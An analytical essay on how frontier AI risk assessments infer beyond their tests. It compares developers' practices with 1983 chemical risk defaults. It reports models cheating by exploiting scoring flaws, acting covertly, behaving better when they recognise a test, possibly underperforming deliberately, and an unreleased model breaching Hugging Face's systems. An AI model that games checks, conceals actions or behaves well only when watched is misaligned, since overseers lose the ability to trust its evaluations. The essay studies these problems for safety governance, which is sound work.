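Suppose a model attempts ten tasks of equal length. It completes four honestly, fails three and cheats on three, for instance by exploiting a flaw in the scoring program. Its success rate is 40% if the assessor counts the cheated tasks as failures, 70% if they count as successes, and 57% (four out of seven) if they are left out. A model's time horizon is the task length at which its success rate falls to 50%, so these tasks are longer than the model's time horizon under the first rule and shorter under the other two.

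Each rule depends on an assumption about what the model would have done without the shortcut. Counting cheating as failure assumes that the model could not have completed the task honestly, which may understate its ability. Counting it as success assumes that the model could have, which may overstate it. Leaving out the tasks where it cheated assumes that it would have done about as well on them as on the rest, but models may cheat more often on tasks they find hard. Someone worried about cyberattacks might also see finding the flaw as a dangerous ability in itself.

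The choice of counting rule doesn't always affect the result. In 2025 Anthropic used software tasks of two to eight hours as an early warning that a model might be able to automate AI research, and all three of METR's estimates are above that range. But if the threshold were 40 hours, a normal working week, the result would depend on the counting rule. Publishing all three figures, as McClellan and North would have wanted, shows how much the estimate depends on the rule. A developer that chose one figure after seeing the scores could pick whichever suited its release plans.

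### What a null result allows

Most evidence about biological risk comes from written tests. Epoch AI, a research institute, found that models' scores on most public multiple-choice tests have rapidly approached the maximum and passed those of human experts. Trials with people are much rarer. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) listed one for Anthropic and none for the six other developers it covered. Anthropic's trial measured only written plans, and the company acknowledged that it was unsure how such results translate into real-world uplift.

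Hong and others tested that step in a randomized trial. They gave 153 novices laboratory tasks in biology, with or without AI models from mid-2025. Of those with AI, 5.2% succeeded overall, compared with 6.6% of those without it. For a single task, the researchers estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success by 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

The study was too small to rule out that AI helps novices in the laboratory. Four of 77 people succeeded in the AI group and five of 76 in the other, so one more success in the AI group would have made the rates almost equal. A rough 95% range for the ratio of the AI group's success rate to the other group's is 0.2 to 2.8. To have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6%, the researchers would have needed about 320 people in each group, four times as many as they had. Toxicologists face the same problem when they test a few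 dozen rats at each dose.

The per-task estimate does not settle the matter either, because making a weapon takes several steps. If there were three similar steps with independent chances of success, an uplift of 1.4 at each would multiply the overall chance of success by 2.7. Using the low and high ends of the plausible range instead would multiply it by 0.4 and 18. Real steps are probably not independent, and a person who fails can try again, so these figures only illustrate how quickly the uncertainty grows with each step.

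For mid-2025 models, the trial is still the better evidence about laboratory work. It suggests that a large uplift on written tasks, such as the 2.53 for Claude Opus 4, may be considerably smaller in the lab. It also casts some doubt on whether that summer's precautionary classifications were necessary. Under Finkel's rule, the classifications would stay because a substantial uplift remains plausible.

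The trial sets no upper limit on the uplift from 2026 models. In Anthropic's planning trials, uplift rose from 1.53 with Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 2.53 with Claude Opus 4, released in the same year. Nobody knows how much of this gain carries over to the laboratory, and by October 2026 no comparable trial of a newer model seemed to have appeared. A developer that cites the 2025 result as reassurance about its latest model is assuming that a year of improvement made no difference, which errs towards understating the risk. Assuming that laboratory uplift has grown as fast as the written scores probably overstates it. Neither Anthropic's 2025 policy nor OpenAI's framework sets an age at which a null result stops counting, although Anthropic required a full reassessment after six months of improvements in elicitation.

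### Good behaviour in a test

Developers also test how models behave, for example whether they deceive users or break rules to complete a task. If a model behaves well in the test, developers infer that it will behave well in use. This inference is weaker if the model behaves well because it has recognised the test.

In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deception by AI models, reported on an attempt to train models not to act covertly, for example by withholding information from the user. In tests unlike the training, the rate at which OpenAI's o3 model acted covertly fell from 13% to 0.4%. However, the models' written reasoning often referred to being tested. When the researchers altered this awareness, they found that the more the models treated a situation as a test, the less often they acted covertly. The researchers could not rule out that awareness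 explained part of the improvement.

A simple calculation shows why this matters. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of test runs but never in those it recognises as tests. If it recognises a share *a* of them, the rate in the remaining runs is:

1% / (1 − *a*)

If the model recognises half the tests, it misbehaves in 2% of the others. If it recognises 80%, the rate is 5%, and at 95% it is 20%. Users would mostly encounter the rate from the unrecognised tests. If the model recognises every test, its good behaviour in them provides no information about how it behaves elsewhere. Developers can estimate *a*, the share of tests the model recognises, from its written reasoning, but this estimate is too low if the model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

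The usual assumption that behaviour in tests represents behaviour in use therefore tends to understate the risk. OpenAI's framework states a partial alternative. If a model might deliberately underperform in a test, assessors should find a way to overcome this or use "a conservative upper bound" based on results where it did not. This is most useful for tests of ability, where one success shows what the model can do. It is harder to apply to tests of behaviour, because good behaviour looks the same whether or not the model has recognised the test.

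Watching the model in ordinary use avoids some of this inference. From August 2026, OpenAI monitored Astra's written reasoning for dangerous actions whenever the model worked as an agent, including during training. This monitoring shows what the model does outside formal tests, if its reasoning reflects what it is about to do.

### Risks, conditions and models that nobody tested

AI assessments have missing defaults too, though developers have stated their assumptions for some of them. OpenAI's framework covers biological and chemical weapons together, but the company prioritizes biological tests and uses the results as indicators for both. Its explanation, that biological weapons could do more harm, is a good reason to test biology first, but it doesn't show that a model weak in biology is also weak in chemistry. Anthropic ran no chemical, radiological or nuclear tests of its own on Claude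 Opus 4 and relied on government partners.

OpenAI formally tracks a danger only if the company can measure it and it meets its other criteria. A threshold without a test would be hard to apply, but this requirement also means that a danger nobody knows how to measure can't trigger safeguards through a threshold, just as an untested pollutant adds nothing to a factory's estimated total risk. Anthropic left persuasion out of its 2025 commitments because it did not think the danger was understood well enough, and OpenAI left it out because it did not fit the company's definition of severe harm. Anthropic also had no formal threshold for cyberattacks, though it promised to keep assessing them. Fifteen months later, cyberattacks were the first danger for which OpenAI judged a model Critical.

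The rules for testing ability in the two companies' 2025 documents also state no assumption about languages. If testers work in English, the unstated assumption is that the result holds in every language. This may be cautious for dangerous abilities, since models often perform best in English, but it may not be for safeguards, because a program that blocks dangerous questions in English could miss them in a language it was trained on less. The companies are more explicit about tools. Anthropic's testers had to consider the tools that a realistic attacker might add, and OpenAI must reassess a model if a significant new feature makes the old report inapplicable.

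Until recently, assessors also gave less weight to harm during testing. OpenAI required many of its safeguards for High models only before release to outsiders, an approach that depends on the test environment containing the model. In the summer of 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Treating the risk to outsiders before release as close to zero was wrong in that case, and OpenAI then tightened its controls on training and testing.

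The most common gap in testing comes from new versions of old models, which developers release faster than they can fully test. Anthropic's 2025 policy required a full assessment if a model was "notably more capable" than the last one to receive it. This meant either at least four times the effective compute, a measure that combines computing power with better algorithms, or six months of accumulated improvements in elicitation. If a model met neither condition, the policy required no further testing. Anthropic applied this rule to Claude Opus 4.1, which kept Opus 4's ASL-3 safeguards without a new full assessment.

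In that case the new model inherited a precaution, so the main risk was keeping safeguards it did not need. The same rule is less cautious when a model inherits a clean result, because an almost fourfold increase in effective compute could take it over a threshold unnoticed. Anthropic at least compared the new model with the last fully assessed one. If it had compared each model only with its predecessor, four releases that each used 1.5 times as much effective compute as the last would have added up to a fivefold increase without a full test. Under OpenAI's looser rule, models derived from one below the High threshold ordinarily need no additional safeguards unless there is reason to believe that their ability has increased significantly.

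The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act, makes a similar allowance for models like those already judged safe. A template from METR (2025) for companies that follow the Code has a section on "similarly safe or safer models". The allowance saves effort on minor updates and makes the assumption of similarity explicit, which the EPA never did for most chemical families. Whether it understates risk depends on how developers establish that two models are alike. Many written tests no longer help much with this, because two models that score near the maximum may still differ considerably in what they can do.

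## Who assesses and who decides on AI risk?

The 1983 committee wrote for public agencies. The EPA earned nothing by approving a solvent, and the solvent's maker did not decide how dangerous it was. An AI developer builds the model, tests it, interprets the results and sets the threshold itself, and it makes money when it releases the model. It can still keep its estimate of a risk separate from its decision about how to respond, but outsiders have trouble telling whether it does.

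### Who writes, reviews and approves

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company's own experts assess the risks and draft a Risk Report every three to six months. Other staff look for weaknesses in the draft. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide both whether the assessment is adequate and what the company will do with its models. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members hold no shares in Anthropic, normally receive the report after those decisions.

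At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group made up of the company's own safety leaders reviews whether safeguards are sufficient. It can recommend release, stronger protections or more testing, but OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision. A board committee oversees those decisions. In August 2026 the company dissolved its Preparedness team, which monitored catastrophic risks, and gave the work to other groups, according to the OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), an AI-generated summary of press reports.

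Google DeepMind's 2025 framework also leaves the decision to the company. If a model reaches one of the framework's "critical capability levels", an internal governance body must find the argument for the model's safety adequate before general release.

| | 1983 proposal for agencies | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the assessment | Agency scientists | Company staff | Company staff |
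| Who reviews it | Independent scientists, before the agency proposes a rule | Company safety leaders | Other staff, and usually some trusted outsiders |
| Who decides | Agency officials | Company leaders | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
| What the public sees | The full assessment, before the decision | Test results and reasons, for major releases | A redacted report every three to six months |

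The 1983 committee accepted that one organisation could both assess a risk and decide what to do about it. It relied on the assessment being published before the decision, so that outsiders could check whether the decision had shaped the estimate. Anthropic's nearest equivalent is to show the unredacted report to at least 200 employees, who can anonymously report breaches of the policy. Until July 2026, it promised to show that version to all staff with ordinary clearance.

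### A pause that depends on competitors

Anthropic's original 2023 policy committed it to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, which took effect on 24 February 2026, replaced that with commitments that depend on competitors. They mainly concern "highly capable" models. A model qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress has accelerated dramatically, probably because AI is doing the research.

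If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it has committed to delay development and release until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it has committed to match their precautions and delay if necessary. In all other cases, including when a single careless competitor is close behind, it has not promised to delay, though it would "strongly consider" doing so.

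Anthropic's commitments apply only when it has good evidence about its rivals, so uncertainty also releases it from them. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in. In 2025, by contrast, it had to add safeguards if it could not tell whether a model had reached a threshold.

Anthropic gave several reasons for the change. Its thresholds had proved more ambiguous than it expected, because its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, but passing did not show that the danger was high. It also said that the political climate had turned against regulation. A single company might be unable to achieve some safeguards for more dangerous models, such as security against the most capable state hackers, which the research institute RAND calls "currently not possible". And if one careful developer stopped while others continued, the developers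 with the weakest protections would set the pace.

The argument about competition is reasonable if rivals would carry on regardless, but every leading developer can make it. If three companies each refuse to pause because the other two might not, nobody pauses, even if all three would prefer a general pause to a race. Anthropic's promise to match careful competitors helps only once all of them have shown they are careful.

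On 10 February 2026 Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 was below its threshold for automating AI research, but added that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective than it would like. Two weeks later it replaced the policy. The timing gives some reason to suspect that the company changed the rule to avoid its consequences, but there is also good reason to rewrite a rule that nobody can apply with confidence.

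A competitor's progress doesn't affect what a model can do, so under the 1983 distinction it belongs to risk management. Anthropic partly follows this distinction. It promises to acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if the model adds little to the risk from other developers' models. If a decision to go ahead relies heavily on how little the model adds, the board and the Trust must also approve the report. This is more open than raising a threshold without saying so because a competitor has caught up.

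### Has progress doubled?

Anthropic has also revised the threshold for automated research twice since February. In April it specified that "double" referred to the rate of progress in AI capabilities, not to researchers' productivity. In July it ruled out cases where progress is steady only because AI is making up for a slowdown elsewhere, and conceded that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

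METR soon produced an estimate to compare with it. From 12 August to 29 October, its researchers examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed staff. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that they concluded Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, but this estimate is also very uncertain.

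Whether this crosses the threshold depends on the baseline. Anthropic's definition requires double the fastest sustained progress it has observed without significant help from AI. The estimate of two just meets that if March 2024 to October 2025 is the right comparison period, but METR warned that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. The definition also requires double the rate Anthropic would expect without AI's help. If AI accounts for 80% of the increase from 1 to 2, the rate without it would have been 1.2, and the actual rate is only about 1.7 times that.

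METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models of 15 July was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR thought the threshold already looked crossed, in a comment quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish promised a report within weeks on where the company stood against its policy.

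Anthropic therefore has to interpret an ambiguous measurement when one interpretation would trigger its delay commitments. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi expects any leading developer to change or work around its threshold if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless. He also expects developers to add precautions for a model that is obviously dangerous but technically below the threshold. If he is right, decisions depend more on the judgement of the people applying the threshold than on the threshold as written.

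### The European division

The European Union's Code of Practice has separate commitments for analysing a risk and for determining whether it is acceptable. A developer must set its acceptance criteria in advance, largely as levels of capability. In the solvent example, this would mean choosing a limit of one in a million before seeing the rat results. The developer must also allow a safety margin for weaknesses in its tests and safeguards, and go ahead only if it finds the risk acceptable.

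Like the 1983 scheme, the Code separates estimating a risk from deciding whether to accept it, but it lets the developer choose the limit. Under a law written by Congress, EPA officials decided how much risk from a solvent was acceptable. Under the Code, a developer proposes its own criteria and safety margin, and if either is too lenient, the developer could accept too much risk even after a careful analysis.

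The European Commission provides a check on AI companies that the 1983 committee did not need to create for public agencies. Under the AI Act, the Commission can demand information, evaluate a model itself and, if necessary, require a company to restrict or withdraw the model. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework explaining how its practices fit the Code and California's law, and kept its Preparedness Framework as the foundation.

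### What outsiders can see and stop

In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot study of the risks from AI agents used inside the companies. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that, with noted exceptions, the companies withheld nothing important to its conclusions. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February Risk Report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, and expected the company to revise the public text. Outside review can therefore improve an assessment even when the reviewer has no power over the model.

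In September Anthropic promised stronger outside assessment. It also signed a voluntary White House accord in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had begun work with access similar to an employee's. It named two other evaluators, SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture.

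Six METR employees have office space, company hardware and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. They can't see customer data or privileged legal communications, and ordinarily can't see details of how the models are built. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* adds that Anthropic cannot veto what they publish and can remove only material in narrow categories fixed beforehand. METR can publicly object if Anthropic removes too much.

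METR had weaker terms for its assessment of Anthropic's progress, which began before the embedded team and was published in November. Anthropic could remove any non-public information. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the company removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, though METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details could show other developers how to go faster. His concern is plausible, but the removals leave readers trusting METR's judgement in place of Anthropic's. They have some reason to, because METR accepts no payment for this work, according to its *Featured Research*. However, it relies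 on companies for access and free use of their models.

| Check | What it can see | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|
| METR's team inside Anthropic | Roughly what the company's own risk assessors see | Nothing, but it can publish criticism without approval |
| Outside review under Anthropic's policy | The Risk Report, with almost nothing removed | Nothing |
| Auditors under the White House accord | What each company agrees to show | Nothing by law |
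| Government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute | Models that developers agree to share | Nothing |
| European Commission | Information it demands, and the model | It can require a company to restrict or withdraw a model |

Anthropic's policy requires outside review only if a model is highly capable and the public report omits information that a reasonable safety researcher would consider important. The Trust can also request a review, and it must approve the choice of reviewers. The reviewers receive the report around the same time as the board, after the chief executive has approved it, and have 30 days to comment. The 1983 committee wanted review to happen before an agency announced its proposal. Anthropic says it will try to hold the review earlier, at least before the board and the Trust consider the report.

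### Do the 1983 objections apply to a company?

The 1983 committee's survey found no clear benefit from separating assessors from policy staff, but it covered agencies whose budgets did not depend on approving chemicals. It is therefore weak evidence about a company preparing to sell shares to the public. The committee's warning about lost credibility applies more strongly to a developer, which has a financial interest in one answer.

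The committee's objection about lost contact is harder to answer, because outsiders need the developer's data. In its published report on Haiku 5.5, Anthropic put the acceleration at 1.7 times. METR used the company's index of test scores and reached 1.9, because it could include models Anthropic had not released. An assessor who saw only public models would have missed part of the change.

However, a developer's staff do not always interpret such data well. In informal polls, Anthropic's employees estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR considered this very weak evidence, because employees had put little effort into their answers and because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company to the same degree. The developer's tests and records are indispensable, but someone else can judge what they show, as in pesticide regulation, where manufacturers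 submit safety tests and the EPA draws the conclusions.

Embedding evaluators keeps them in contact with the developer, but it makes their independence harder to protect. Anthropic compares them to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but acknowledges that the comparison is imperfect. Bank examiners have a regulator's legal powers behind them, whereas METR has an agreement with the company it is examining. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs objected that six people would spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. His company sells security services, but his objection is reasonable, since one small team has to follow everything a large developer does.

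The committee's remaining worry was that outside assessments would arrive late. METR's study of Anthropic took 11 weeks. If the pace of progress has doubled, the company advanced as far in that time as it once did in five months. A slow review does little good if the company can release new models while waiting for it, and Anthropic says the laboratory trials it supported had this problem.

But if release has to wait for the review, far fewer people are exposed to the model during a delay. With chemicals, exposure continued, and people went on breathing benzene while OSHA prepared its case. Delaying a model's release mainly hurts the developer and those who would have benefited from the model. It doesn't fully protect people, because a model can do harm during testing, as the Hugging Face breach showed, and a competitor may release something similar first.

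A rule that covered every leading developer would largely remove the problem of competitors. Anthropic itself writes that it would probably be best for third parties to govern all these developers and decide which safety arguments are adequate. That would give outsiders more power than the 1983 committee wanted, since its reviewers could criticise an assessment but not overrule the agency.

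## What could declared defaults for frontier AI say?

*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) seems to be the closest published proposal to a set of declared defaults. It proposes that regulators require AI developers to publish and justify the assumptions behind their evaluations, and that outside experts review the justifications. A developer whose justification was inadequate would have to stop development. Unlike the EPA's guidelines, the proposal offers no substitute assumption for a developer that cannot justify its own.

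### Existing proposals

Barnett and Thiergart list three assumptions about an existing model: that testers have thought of every way it could cause harm, that a model that fails a safe substitute task would also fail the dangerous one, and that testers have brought out its full ability. Developers might be able to justify these assumptions for harm caused by people misusing the model, if testers understand the methods of attack as well as attackers do. It is much less clear how developers could justify them for a model acting on its own, which might find a route no human would take or deliberately do badly in the test. Since developers cannot yet justify many of these assumptions, a regulator who applied the proposal strictly might have to stop most work on frontier models.

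A **safety case** also puts the burden of proof on the developer. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The British nuclear industry formally introduced the method in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). Under the version in *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), developers must state their assumptions and the conditions in which the argument holds. Many safety cases rest on the claim that a model is too weak to cause a catastrophe. *Safety Cases* (2024) treats this claim as cautious only if the developer shows a large margin of safety, since someone may later add tools that make a weak model dangerous.

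Few proposals specify the size of the margin. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) requires developers to leave a margin that is "appropriate" for the risk and allows for abilities gained after the assessment, poor elicitation, the past accuracy of similar assessments, and safeguards that fail. If a developer plans to publish a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) suggests setting the threshold halfway to the level of a human expert.

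Raman and colleagues also suggest that a developer could compare its threshold with the upper end of an uplift estimate's range, and run a larger study if the range includes the threshold. By that rule, Anthropic's planning trial of Claude Opus 4 would have been inconclusive, because Anthropic regarded an uplift of 5 as significant and the trial's range reached 6.3.

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) uses the lower end instead. Its proposed minimum for cyberattacks relies on a test in which a model attempts a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. Developers would have to strengthen safeguards once the lower confidence limit on the model's rate of completing the whole attack is above zero, with the number of attempts and the computing budget fixed beforehand. A single success in any number of attempts puts the limit above zero, so one result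 can trigger the rule, although the lower limit is meant to prevent that. The rule is still sensible, because one success shows that the model can complete the attack.

The difficulty arises with models that fail. Claude Opus 4.6 failed all ten of its attempts, and Anterola and colleagues list its success rate as below 5%. But ten failures are compatible with a true rate as high as 31%, and by the same method it would take 72 failures in a row to show that the rate was below 5%. A developer that uses the lower limit presumes that the model is safe until it succeeds, while using the upper limit means presuming that it may be dangerous until it has failed enough times. Statistics cannot determine which presumption to start from, so somebody has to choose a default.

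### The argument in four premises

The case for declaring defaults has four premises:

1. Assessors have to infer beyond what their tests show.
2. If they declare no assumption, they use one anyway.
3. An undeclared assumption can shift to suit a release.
4. Declaring an assumption costs less than it saves.

The need to infer is hard to dispute, because testers can't let a model help someone release a pathogen. An assessor who can't justify an inference could refuse to draw it, as Barnett and Thiergart recommend. Refusing is more practical for AI than for chemicals, because a developer can keep an unreleased model to itself. But a developer that holds a model back for lack of evidence is assuming the model is dangerous, which is also a default.

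Developers that release their models have usually assumed the opposite, that a model which does badly on substitute tasks is unlikely to be dangerous. An assessor can avoid choosing by reporting several possibilities, as METR did when it counted cheating in three ways. But whoever decides whether to release the model has to act on one of those possibilities.

Developers under pressure to release a model have had chances to choose the inference that suits the release, but nobody seems to have shown that any did. Anthropic discounted some tests of Claude Opus 4 after seeing the scores, and it twice revised its threshold for automated research while its models were approaching that threshold. But in several unclear cases, OpenAI and Anthropic took the cautious reading. Developers can also rewrite declared rules, as Anthropic did, but outsiders can then see the change and ask for reasons.

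The hardest premise to test is that the benefits of declaring assumptions outweigh the burdens. Writing down an assumption takes little effort for a developer that already runs the tests. Getting a whole industry to agree on one may take much more. OSHA, for example, spent three years on a cancer rule that it had never used for an assessment by 1983. Acting on a cautious assumption is a greater burden still, because it means delayed releases, refused questions and extra security, and nobody has reliably weighed these against the harm avoided. A developer could declare a lenient assumption with just as little effort. The premise therefore supports declaring assumptions, but anyone who wants them to be cautious must also argue that being too lenient is worse than being too cautious.

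### Six candidate rules

The following six rules are analogous to the EPA's defaults but are not an existing standard. Developers and researchers have published parts of several of them, but no company or regulator appears to have adopted all six.

| Default | Scientific basis | Policy judgement | Likely error | What would displace it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An untested dangerous ability is not presumed absent | Related abilities tend to improve together | An unnecessary safeguard is better than a missed danger | Safeguards on harmless models | A direct test, or a clean result from a stronger model |
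| A measured ability is a lower bound | A success proves an ability, but a failure may reflect a poor test | The developer should have to show where the limit is | Overstating a model that testers have already pushed hard | Serious further effort, including by outsiders, that doesn't raise the score |
| Success on a test carries over to real use | Some tests closely copy the dangerous task | Act before anyone demonstrates harm | Overstating the danger if real work needs skills the test omits | A trial of a safe version of the real task |
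| Good behaviour in a recognised test is weak evidence | Some models behave better when they recognise a test | Don't rely on good behaviour that may end with the test | Undervaluing a model that always behaves well | Similar behaviour in unrecognised tests and monitored use |
| A rule fixed beforehand settles how to score ambiguous runs | Nobody can observe what the model would have done without the shortcut | Consistency matters more than the best answer in each case | Either direction, depending on the rule | A rerun after testers fix the flaw |
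| Ability keeps growing at the measured rate until somebody retests | Past measurements show rapid, fairly regular growth | The developer should bear the cost of late testing | Overstating ability if progress slows, understating it if progress speeds up | A new test |

An untested ability needs an assumed level, just as an untested chemical needs an assumed potency. A developer could assume that a model is as dangerous in an untested field as in the nearest tested one. If biology tests showed that a model needed strong safeguards, the developer would add safeguards against chemical weapons too. OpenAI does something similar when it uses biological tests as indicators of both biological and chemical risk. This default would cause far fewer false alarms than assuming that a model has every imaginable ability, though it can't cover a danger that nobody has thought of.

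Treating a measured ability as a lower bound has the firmest basis. Anterola and colleagues cite results from the network attack test in which models did up to 59% better when testers raised the computing budget tenfold, with no sign of levelling off. A model that fails at one budget may therefore succeed at a larger one. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) notes that the European Code already requires at least state-of-the-art elicitation that matches what potential attackers could do. This narrows the gap between measured ability and what attackers can achieve, but attackers can also use methods invented after the test. Developers could estimate how much to add to a measured score by retesting old models with new methods and recording how far the scores rise.

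The assumption that test success carries over to real use is the most likely to be wrong, as the laboratory trial with novices suggests. A developer could reasonably apply the default in full only to tests that closely resemble the real task. For other tests, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) tried asking experts how much a success should change a risk estimate, in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*. In their illustration, an expert learns that a model has solved one hacking problem and raises the estimated chance of creating working malware by 5%.

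That default applies only to success at the test task. To infer safety from failure, an assessor has to show that nobody could do the dangerous task without also being able to do the test task.

If a model behaves well in all of 1,000 test runs, its true rate of misbehaviour is probably below 0.3%. If the model recognised 800 of those runs as tests, an assessor who disregards them has only 200 left, and the limit rises to 1.5%. Testers would need about 800 more unrecognised runs, all without misbehaviour, to bring it back to 0.3%. Disregarding the recognised runs entirely is probably too strict, since they still show that the model can behave well.

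The scoring rule is mostly a policy choice. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) recommends agreeing on thresholds when designing a test instead of debating them during it, and the same reasoning applies to scoring. A developer might count a model's attack on the scoring program as a success in a hacking test but as a failure in a test of laboratory planning. Testers can often settle the question by fixing the flaw it exploited and running the task again, so this default should be easy to override.

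### Six months without retesting

An assessor who assumes continued growth needs a growth rate, and the measured rates differ. In January 2026, METR put the doubling time of its time horizon at about seven months for models since 2019, but at 89 days for those since 2024. Later estimates from the UK's AI Security Institute and Anthropic were about four months. If the doubling time is *D*, the horizon grows by a factor of 2^(*t*/*D*) over a period *t*.

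Suppose a developer's best model has a time horizon of 10 hours, and its policy calls for stronger safeguards at 40 hours.

| Doubling time | Growth in six months | Assumed horizon after six months | Time until 40 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 1.8 times | 18 hours | 14 months |
| 4 months | 2.8 times | 28 hours | 8 months |
| 89 days | 4.1 times | 41 hours | Just under 6 months |

After six months, the developer would have to act only if it assumed the fastest rate. The last column could also set an expiry date for the original result. A fourfold margin lasts two doublings and a twofold margin lasts one, so at the fastest rate a model measured at 20 hours would need a new test after 89 days.

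These doubling times compare successive models. After release, a single model's ability grows only as people find better prompts and tools for it or the developer updates it. The default therefore suits a developer's newest models, including new versions that inherit an old assessment, but it would probably overstate how fast an old, unchanged model improves.

Under the European Commission's Code, developers must update their reports on their most capable models at least every six months. They can skip an update if the model's abilities and behaviour are unchanged, they will release a more capable model within a month, or the model counts as similarly safe to one already assessed. Developers also accept that they should consider current trends when identifying risks, but they don't have to apply a growth rate to old test results.

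### Five tasks in a row

Suppose a project requires five laboratory tasks, each dependent on the one before. If AI provides an uplift of 1.4 on every task, as estimated in the novice trial, the overall uplift is 1.4^5, or about 5.4. At the ends of the trial's plausible range, 0.74 and 2.62, it would be about 0.22 and 123.

An uplift of 123 is possible only if people without AI succeed less than about 0.8% of the time, because the chance of success can't exceed 100%. That means they would have to complete each task less than 38% of the time. If they complete each task half the time, AI can at most double their chance on each one, and the overall uplift can't exceed 32.

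Even when the figure of 123 is possible, it depends on why the estimate of 1.4 might be wrong. If AI helps equally with every task and the trial misjudged how much, one error affects all five tasks and 123 is the right upper limit. If the uplift varies independently from task to task, high and low values partly cancel, and the upper limit is only about 22. An assessor who multiplies five upper limits without checking which case applies could overstate the risk more than fivefold.

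She can avoid impossible results by working with success rates instead of multipliers. Anterola and colleagues do this for cyberattacks by multiplying together the chances of completing each stage, given that the attacker has completed the earlier ones. Success rates also help officials see what an uplift means in practice. If novices complete each of five tasks 60% of the time alone and 84% with AI, their chance of finishing all five rises from 8% to 42%, an uplift of 5.4. The same uplift could also mean a rise from 0.1% to 0.5%.

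### When should an AI default give way?

AI researchers disagree so widely that they may never reach the consensus Finkel required for dropping a cautious default. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) argues that when harm could be irreversible, a lack of scientific consensus is no reason to postpone prevention. This supports keeping a cautious default while researchers disagree. But Finkel also wanted general agreement that a more cautious assumption was plausible before anyone adopted it, and waiting for that agreement could postpone prevention.

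The 2009 committee's test, that the alternative must be clearly superior, would let evaluators replace a default sooner. Suppose outside specialists spend three months trying to raise a model's score on a hacking test and fail. They can't show that a better method is implausible, so under Finkel's rule the score remains a lower bound. Under the 2009 rule, they could treat it as close to the model's limit. This is risky when a developer judges its own evidence, because the developer has an interest in finding the alternative clearly superior.

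Reporting both readings, as McClellan and North would, is cheap enough to accompany either rule but can't replace one.

The best rule probably depends on whether a mistake can be undone. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) likewise holds that the seriousness of the consequences helps determine how strong the evidence must be. A developer can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, so clear superiority, as judged by outsiders, may be enough. If it publishes the weights, it can't get them back, so Finkel's stricter test is easier to defend. Even a model on the developer's servers could do lasting harm before it was withdrawn, so the difference is one of degree.

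### AI has no radiation biology

The EPA based its straight line on radiation experiments and a theory of how cancers develop. AI assessors have no comparable theory connecting a test score to harm. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes risk modelling for frontier AI as being at an early stage, with little or no historical data on some of the most severe risks. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), analysts estimate how often people attempt an attack, how likely they are to succeed and how much harm follows. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) applies this method to nine cyber risks, but its results are tentative.

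Anterola and colleagues made a similar calculation for a model capable of the full network attack. To keep expected extra damage below $1 billion a year, safeguards would have to cut people's effective access to about 1.5% of what public release would give them. But the researchers chose many of the inputs themselves and present the figure as an illustration. For biological weapons, they found the evidence too thin to support any number.

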